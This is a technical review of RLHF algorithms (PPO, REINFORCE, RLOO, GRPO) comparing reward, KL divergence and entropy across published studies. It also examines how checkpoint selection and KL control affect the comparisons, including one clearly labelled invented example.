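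| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The paper reports that REINFORCE beats PPO by "3.2% to 20.3%", measured in percentage points. The upper figure is the gap between vanilla policy gradient and PPO on Llama, which is 63% in relative terms. The lower figure is close to REINFORCE's 3.1-point lead on summaries. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about two points, so the lead on summaries could be due to chance, but the leads on dialogue are too large for that.

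All methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the same KL coefficient on each dataset (0.03 for summaries, 0.10 for dialogue) and two gradient steps per batch. In the Pythia runs, each step used half of a batch of 512, so no response was used twice. The study therefore didn't test PPO with several passes over each batch, which is how most people run it. The rate of $10^{-6}$ was the lowest that Ahmadian and colleagues tried for any method, so the best rate for PPO may be lower.

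The paper did not match KL between PPO and the simpler methods, and it reports no KL for PPO. RLOO also had more data, since it drew two or four responses to each prompt, so REINFORCE with a single response is the fairer comparison for PPO.

In Ahmadian and colleagues' ablations of PPO on Llama, reward rose steadily as $w$ went from 0 to 1. Removing the clip made little difference, because it affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing the ratio as well helped slightly if anything. They attribute the small effect of both to the strong starting point. After the first token, their fine-tuned Llama puts about 60% of the probability on a single token at each step and over 90% on the top 16, so few updates are extreme enough to need restraining. With a reference model this uneven, two policies at the same KL can also have quite different entropies.

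RLOO has an advantage that bears on diversity more directly. With two responses, its gradient is

$$\tfrac12\big(R(y_1)-R(y_2)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2)\big).$$

If the reward model scores both responses equally, $R(y_1)-R(y_2)$ contains only the KL penalty, and the update lowers the probability of whichever response has gained more relative to the reference model. This moves their odds back toward the starting value. A baseline averaged over all past rewards doesn't have this effect, so on easy prompts REINFORCE should show more of the drift described by the two-response model.

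### Were REINFORCE's responses more varied?

They were less varied by the paper's scores. Ahmadian and colleagues measured this on the Llama dialogue models, where PPO's win rate also trailed the simpler methods by the most.

| Method | Mean length (tokens) | Perplexity | Diversity, single words | Diversity, word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | 60.6 | 27.6 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 58.6 | 29.2 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
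| REINFORCE | 47.2 | 27.2 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 39.1 | 39.0 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| PPO | 16.5 | 40.4 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The diversity scores divide the number of distinct words (or word pairs) by the total number, so longer text scores lower because words recur. Across all eight methods in the study, including three not shown here, methods with longer responses have lower diversity scores, apart from ties. Multiplying the single-word score by the length gives about 5.6 distinct words per response for PPO and 6.1 for REINFORCE, so PPO's high score mostly reflects its very short answers.

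A 16-token answer with fewer than six distinct words would be gibberish, so the counts are probably pooled over all the test prompts. The models also answered by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and gives one response per prompt, so neither score shows whether a policy would repeat itself when sampled several times on one prompt. The study has no entropy figures for the trained policies.

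Perplexity comes closer to measuring concentration. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token that a policy gives to the human-preferred test responses. PPO scored 40.4 and REINFORCE 27.2, so PPO's average log probability on those responses was about 0.40 nats lower per token. This gap would appear if the policy had narrowed to a few kinds of answer, but also if it had only learned to stop after 16 tokens. Vanilla policy gradient, which has no clipping, scored almost as badly as PPO. The higher perplexity therefore seems to be associated with the learned value model and token-level credit that those two methods share, rather than with clipping.

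The paper's robustness tests don't include PPO. They compare RLOO with RAFT, which samples several responses and fine-tunes on the best one. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5, RAFT lost much more reward than RLOO at the two higher levels, because noise changes which response ranks first. They also varied the KL coefficient, with two responses per prompt. At 0.1, both methods reached the same KL from the reference model but RLOO earned more reward, so by the gap identity it was closer to the reward-tilted policy. This is one of the few matched comparisons in this literature, though it doesn't determine whether RAFT was too sharp or too diffuse. At coefficients from 0.25 to 1, RAFT earned less reward and moved further from the reference.

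### Equal reward at equal KL

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* removes the clipped policy-gradient loss and keeps the other settings from PPO. Its starting point is the form of the KL-regularized optimum. For the best policy, the value of choosing token $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V(s).$$

The method defines $Q$ this way for the current policy and fits it to the observed rewards by least squares, which also changes the policy. If each fit were exact, the updates would match those of a PPO variant that penalizes KL divergence from the previous policy instead of clipping. At the setting used in the experiments, that penalty has zero weight.

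Both methods trained Pythia-1B with four passes over each batch of 192 responses, for about 1,560 updates in all. Sweeping the KL coefficient gave both nearly the same curve of reward against KL, as noted in the learning-rate section. But the curves fluctuated where they should only rise, so noise could be masking a modest difference between the methods.

The learning-rate ablation covers rates above and below the default of $1.4\times10^{-5}$. Some differences between rates persisted after smoothing. The default did well for both methods on both tasks, and PPO was, if anything, more sensitive to the rate. The ablation reports only validation reward, so it would not show whether two rates reached the same reward at very different KLs. A separate ablation found $w=0.95$ close to optimal for the new method, which conflicts with *Back to Basics*, where $w=1$ was best for PPO.

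Two policies can have the same reward and KL but differ in concentration. If all eleven responses in the earlier example earned the same reward, the policy that always gives A and the policy spread over the other ten would fall on the same point of the plot. The exception is a policy that earns the highest reward possible at its KL, since only the reward-tilted policy does so. Drawing the reward-tilted curve on the same plot would have shown how close the two methods came to this maximum.

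GPT-4o mini preferred the new method's responses to PPO's at every KL coefficient, so the two methods' outputs may have differed. The comparison showed each pair of responses in both orders but used only 32 prompts per dataset, so the evidence is weak.

### Comparisons that report entropy

Most recent comparisons rank the algorithms by reward or accuracy, and the rankings disagree. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, describes a project on logic puzzles in which PPO clearly beat REINFORCE++ and GRPO. The project's PPO used $w=1$, which makes it closer to REINFORCE with a learned baseline than to the PPO that lost in *Back to Basics*.

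*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* reports entropy for RLOO, GRPO and LOOP, which combines RLOO's advantages with PPO's ratios and clipping. RLOO took one update on the whole batch, while GRPO and LOOP made two passes over each batch in mini-batches. All three trained low-rank adapters with AdamW at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. The tasks were AppWorld, where a model writes code to operate simulated apps, and AIME mathematics. Each table cell gives the change in entropy per token at the best checkpoint, then the score on AppWorld's normal test set or AIME 2024, averaged over three runs.

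| Model and task | RLOO | GRPO | LOOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AppWorld | +4%, 53% | −64%, 46% | −53%, 40% |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | −36%, 77% | −57%, 67% | −60%, 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | −29%, 47% | −47%, 45% | Not listed |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | +28%, 53% | +40%, 51% | Not listed |

RLOO kept more entropy than GRPO in three of the four settings and scored at least as well in all of them. The paper also derives why RLOO can still lose entropy. For a policy with one logit per response, a small step along the exact gradient changes entropy by approximately

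$$-\alpha\sum_y\pi(y)^2\,A(y)\,\big(\log\pi(y)-\overline{\log\pi}\big),$$

where $\overline{\log\pi}$ is the policy's average log probability. If the likelier responses tend to be the better ones, the sum is positive and entropy falls. Nothing in the formula depends on which algorithm supplied the advantages. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied the same quantity, and according to *ENVS* (2026) they found it positive throughout training for PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ alike.

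*ENVS* concludes that policy-gradient training on a model's own samples can't raise entropy without an explicit bonus. The table contradicts this, since RLOO's entropy rose 28% on AIME with the larger model. The formula is also only a first-order estimate. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports a case where such an estimate predicted constant entropy, but the measured entropy changed in a way that depended on clipping.

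Clipping introduces a rounding problem that RLOO avoids. Common training libraries round log probabilities to a 16-bit format before computing the ratio. For log probabilities between −8 and −16, neighbouring values in that format are 0.0625 apart, about a third of the distance to the usual clip at $\ln1.2=0.18$. With rounding, more tokens reached the upper edge of the clip and fewer reached the lower one, which holds back rare tokens. Rounding changed the clipping outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. But when it was fixed and training used a more precise format, DAPO's entropy on Qwen3-8B rose rapidly instead of collapsing. Some reported differences between PPO-style and REINFORCE-style training may therefore come from rounding.

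### Fewer updates or a gentler method

LOOP and RLOO compute identical advantages, so a single LOOP step on the whole batch would be an RLOO step. The gap between their columns therefore comes from LOOP's extra updates and the ratios and clipping that accompany them. This makes the comparison another experiment on sample reuse, and its Qwen3 results agree with those of He et al. and Jin et al., who saw entropy fall faster with more updates per batch.

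LOOP's extra updates also move the policy further from its starting point. If a batch holds six attempts at each of AppWorld's 90 training tasks, LOOP makes about eight updates for every one of RLOO's, at the same learning rate. RLOO may then have kept more entropy because its policy moved less overall. RLOO's higher success rate on unseen tasks doesn't rule this out. A policy that had only moved less far along the same reward-tilted path should have a lower success rate, but with only 90 training tasks, LOOP may have earned more reward in training and generalized worse.

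The same paper also found the opposite pattern. On Qwen2.5-32B, RLOO's entropy collapsed quickly on AppWorld while LOOP's did not, and LOOP scored slightly higher, at 75% against 72%. Qwen2.5 solved nearly 40% of the tasks before training, compared with under 10% for the Qwen3 models. By the formula above, a model that already prefers good responses should lose entropy faster, but this applies to both methods and doesn't explain why LOOP kept more entropy. REINFORCE can also collapse with exact gradients and no sample reuse, as the theory section showed, so making only one update per batch doesn't always prevent collapse.

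*Back to Basics* used the same number of updates for each method, so update count cannot explain the differences it found, but it did not measure entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* measured entropy without equalizing updates or KL. Measuring KL in the second study would take little extra compute. Because it trained only low-rank adapters, switching them off recovers the reference model, and one more pass over the sampled responses with that model would give the KL at every checkpoint.

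## Which checkpoint is kept

The entropies in the comparison of RLOO, GRPO and LOOP came from each run's best-scoring checkpoint. These checkpoints can be at different steps and different KLs, so the entropy differences may partly reflect which checkpoints were kept. A study can keep the checkpoint with the highest training reward, the one at a planned step, the one at a chosen KL, or the one with the best score on held-out prompts. This choice affects how sharp the released model is, and it can create or hide a difference between two settings.

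### Two invented runs

Suppose two runs train the same model, one at twice the learning rate of the other. All numbers in the next two tables are invented. KL grows with the square of the step count, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for PPO without a penalty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). This growth is expected when successive updates push in the same direction, and it means that the fast run has four times the KL at any step. The reference model's entropy is 80 nats.

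| Run | Step | KL (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Training reward | Held-out win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 0.6 | 75 | 1.0 | 48% |
| Slow | 200 | 2.5 | 70 | 2.1 | 55% |
| Slow | 300 | 5.6 | 65 | 3.1 | 60% |
| Slow | 400 | 10 | 60 | 4.2 | 63% |
| Fast | 100 | 2.5 | 69 | 2.0 | 54% |
| Fast | 200 | 10 | 57 | 3.9 | 62% |
| Fast | 300 | 22.5 | 45 | 5.6 | 57% |
| Fast | 400 | 40 | 33 | 7.0 | 45% |

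At step 400 the fast run's entropy is 27 nats lower. At a KL of 10, which the fast run reaches at step 200, its entropy is only 3 nats lower, so the other 24 nats come from it having moved further in KL. The 3-nat gap matters for the claim about equal KL because the fast run also earns less reward at that KL (3.9 against 4.2), and lower entropy with lower reward at the same KL indicates excess sharpening.

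Each selection rule gives a different answer about the same two runs.

| Rule | Slow run keeps | Fast run keeps | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 200 | Step 200 | Step 200 | 13 nats |
| Highest training reward | Step 400 | Step 400 | 27 nats |
| Highest held-out win rate | Step 400 | Step 200 | 3 nats |
| KL of 2.5 | Step 200 | Step 100 | 1 nat |

Choosing checkpoints by training reward exaggerates the effect ninefold, and matching them at a single low KL nearly hides it. The held-out rule happens to match the KLs because the win rate in this example depends mostly on KL. In a real sweep, a fixed-step rule could also compare a policy whose reward has collapsed with one whose reward hasn't. In Song and colleagues' runs, reward collapsed once the sum of the learning rates over training steps reached a fixed total.

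### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues studied when optimizing an imperfect reward model starts to hurt. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its judgements, then used PPO to optimize a policy against a proxy. As KL grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising for much longer.

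They then varied the KL coefficient for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier and at a smaller KL, an effect they compared to early stopping. They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

If that holds, a developer could drop the penalty and stop at the desired KL. The stopped and penalized runs would still be different policies, because Gao and colleagues found that penalized runs had a higher proxy score at a given KL. A reader asked them for the KL between two such policies, but they did not have the data. By the gap identity from the first section, the penalized run is closer to the reward-tilted policy at that KL, so the stopped run has wasted more of its KL. Some of that waste could be excess sharpening, but Gao and colleagues did not report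 entropy, so the stopped run could also be too diffuse.

PPO also limits how far the policy moves, even without an explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues point out that its objective implicitly penalizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the distance from a recent policy, which makes the KL from the initial model grow much more slowly if the implementation is well tuned. They do not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The learning rate and the number of passes both affect how well the limit works, so changing either could plausibly change the "early stopping" result.

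Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimized, because a policy can change in ways that raise KL without affecting reward. The drift in the two-response model is one such change. Matching KL still helps isolate this drift, as long as one also measures reward and entropy.

### Steering runs to the same KL

The controller mentioned in the first section, which adjusts $\beta$ to hold a run at a target KL, comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used it in some experiments because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. Its rule is

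$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

At the limit of 2% per adjustment, doubling $\beta$ takes about 35 adjustments. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for text with positive sentiment, in continuations of about 24 tokens.

With this controller, a difference between learning rates should instead appear in the value at which $\beta$ settles and in the reward at that point. In the two-response model, the controller would have to raise $\beta$ to offset the extra drift at a higher rate, so these two quantities would show how much KL the drift used up.

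Ziegler and colleagues also plotted the curve missing from *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, the best achievable reward at each KL. They estimated it for a small GPT-2 model with a known reward by sampling from the reference model and reweighting the samples. After two million continuations, PPO's reward was well below this curve, and much longer training closed most of the gap. Training length therefore changes a policy even when its KL stays fixed, and a short run at the right KL can still be far from the reward-tilted policy. They plotted reward rather than entropy, so we don't know whether the short run's policy was more or less concentrated than the reward-tilted one.

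The controller can fail when it reacts too slowly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with adaptive control whose reward began to drop midway through training. It attributes the drop to the policy having already moved far from its starting point, so that the KL term grew until it dominated the reward. Newer controllers are designed to avoid such swings. The one in *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, adds terms for the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and has a target range of 0.10 to 0.20 for the KL per token. With a per-token target, the total KL still depends on response length. At 0.15 nats per token, it is 15 nats for a response of 100 tokens and 150 for one of 1,000.

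Most current recipes don't use a KL target. According to RLHF Book's lecture, practice has moved back to a small fixed $\beta$ or no KL term at all, and the widely used training library TRL has deleted its controller. Some studies filter runs by KL. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control and still discarded every run whose final KL exceeded 20, because runs above that tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward. Such a filter is sensible for choosing a model, but in a study of hyperparameters it would remove the runs that drifted most and make the remaining settings look more alike than they are.

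### Scores that peak before the end

A held-out score often peaks well before training ends. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same ranked pairs. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and saved checkpoints during a single pass over the data. When the KL constraint was loose, the win rate generally peaked after about a quarter of the data and then fell as KL kept rising. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

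Neither the loss nor the accuracy on ranked pairs was closely related to a checkpoint's win rate, so these training statistics would not have shown where the peak was. Unlike PPO, these methods do not sample from the policy during training, so the peak may come at a different point in PPO.

Verifiable rewards can produce a similar pattern. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on competition mathematics and grouped the test questions by the starting model's accuracy. The figures below are from the run without regularization.

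| Step | Accuracy (%), questions starting below 20% | Starting at 20–40% | Starting above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.7 | 31.9 | 83.0 |
| 250 | 15.2 | 39.0 | 87.0 |
| 500 | 14.9 | 38.5 | 88.0 |
| 750 | 13.9 | 36.7 | 87.2 |
| 1,000 | 14.3 | 37.6 | 87.9 |

Accuracy on the harder questions was highest at step 250, while accuracy on the easiest was highest at step 500 and had barely changed by step 1,000. The chosen checkpoint therefore depends on the mix of questions in the held-out set. Ackermann and colleagues interpret the decline on harder questions as the policy concentrating on easy ones. Since entropy falls during most GRPO runs, a later checkpoint is probably sharper too, but they did not measure sharpness.

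Even a reliable held-out score is a poor guide to a checkpoint's KL, because the score's peak is broad. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with $R(d)=d\,(c_1-c_2\ln d)$, where $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fitted constants. This formula peaks at $d^*=e^{c_1/c_2-1}$. The gain is 95% of its maximum at half the peak's KL and 92% at twice the peak's KL. Two checkpoints can therefore have almost equal scores when one has four times the KL of the other.

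Noise makes the choice even less certain. A win rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the best measured score will on average be about 2.4 points too high, and chance will determine the winner's KL. Selection raises the best measured score more in runs with more checkpoints or with scores that fluctuate more. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes the bias from its score, but the choice of KL remains arbitrary.

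### Resets and averaged weights

A developer can also change the run itself instead of choosing a checkpoint from it. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, argue that the number of epochs in an RLHF study is arbitrary because developers stop runs before drift becomes catastrophic, rather than at convergence. Their method keeps an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, which lags behind the policy. At fixed intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and resets the average to the initial model.

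They tested it on LLaMA-7B, trained to answer technical questions, with the same KL coefficient as the PPO baseline. Around the second reset, the KL from the initial model dropped sharply while the reward stayed about the same. At the end, the model trained with resets solved 11.0% of the HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt, the same as before training, compared with 7.8% for PPO. The gap is about five problems out of 164. With resets, KL rises and falls during training, so the step number no longer shows how far the policy has moved. Whether the checkpoint kept is from just before or just after a reset can change the KL a lot and the reward only a little.

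Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore plotted reward against drift across the whole run. On a task of writing positive film reviews, larger KL coefficients gave PPO a better tradeoff between reward and drift but slowed training. This does not necessarily contradict the early-stopping result, because they scored policies with the reward model used in training and measured drift by how poorly the policy predicted real reviews. At a given KL, Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty raised the training reward but not the gold score.

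Ackermann and colleagues found that periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference, which does not alter the policy's weights, did change the gold score. For Pythia-1B on Reddit summaries, the resets gave a higher gold score at a given KL from the initial model than any fixed $\beta$ they tried, and raised the win rate against human summaries from 62% to 78%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the win rate did not improve (82.0% against 82.5%).

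Reference resets would follow the reward-tilted path if every round reached its optimum. If runs with and without resets had both reached their optima, they would have had the same policy, and so the same gold score, at equal KL. Their gold scores differed, so at least one kind of run must have left the path. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to training moving towards regions where small parameter changes matter less and the reward model is more accurate. They also found that each round had to continue after the reward levelled off, which is when a developer watching the reward would stop.

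*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba) replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy, so a comparison also requires separately measuring the KL from the original model.

### Entropy from one checkpoint to the next

Most reports that track entropy during GRPO training show it falling steadily. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found that the entropy of Pythia-2.8B's first response token fell after every epoch, while sampled responses became more similar. The trained model's lead over the starting model shrank when the comparison used the best of several responses from each, so part of its gain came from concentrating on good responses that the starting model could already write. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) reports the same downward trend in entropy for GRPO on three model families, so in such runs a later checkpoint has a more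 concentrated policy.

The trend in entropy depends on the algorithm. *Back to Basics*, a 2026 paper that revisits exploration in reasoning models (not Ahmadian and colleagues' study of the same title), describes a method under which entropy first fell, then rose and levelled off. For that method, an early checkpoint could be the sharpest.

Entropy is a reasonable but imperfect guide to diversity during a run. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between entropy and the variety of word sequences in the responses. *Search-E1* (2026) uses mean token entropy to choose which checkpoint from a round of self-distillation to use for the next round of exploration. In its tests, three measures of diversity, taken from five responses per question, followed entropy closely.

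Two policies with the same entropy can still differ in how many tasks they solve. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares two models after GRPO, one of which had first been trained to predict its environment's outputs. That model kept more entropy and solved more tasks within 16 attempts. Raising the other model's sampling temperature from 0.60 to 0.64 gave it the same entropy but did not help it solve any additional tasks.

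The choice of checkpoint also matters when training continues from it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), models first trained on signals from their own outputs, then switched to GRPO from the checkpoint at either step 50 or step 105. In the most collapsed case, the later start peaked at an accuracy of 0.139 and ended at 0.129, while the earlier one peaked at 0.143. With a different initial reward, the two starts finished almost level, at 0.148 and 0.151. Sharpness at the switch lowered accuracy only when it was extreme, and even then the two peaks differed by only 0.004.

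*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks output diversity at checkpoints from every stage of three training sequences of Olmo 3, an open model family. The same training method affected diversity differently depending on the data used earlier, so comparing only the final released models can't show which stage or setting caused a loss.

### Comparing runs fairly

A fair comparison requires several checkpoints from every run, plotted as entropy and per-input diversity against KL from the original reference model. When KL grows with the square of the step count, most checkpoints saved at equal step intervals land at high KL. Saving a checkpoint whenever the measured KL passes a preset value, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 nats, is better because it gives fast and slow runs checkpoints at similar KL. Comparisons should stay within the range of KL that both runs reach.

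*Don't Mask the Environment* measures entropy in two ways. Self-entropy, the quantity in the identity linking KL and entropy, is measured on text the policy itself wrote. Fixed-state entropy is measured on the same saved text for every checkpoint, which shows whether a drop in entropy reflects sharper predictions or only a move to more predictable text.

A developer still has to choose one checkpoint to release, and can mark it on the curve. Readers can then tell whether a model is sharper because a training setting shifted the whole curve or because the developer chose a checkpoint further along it.
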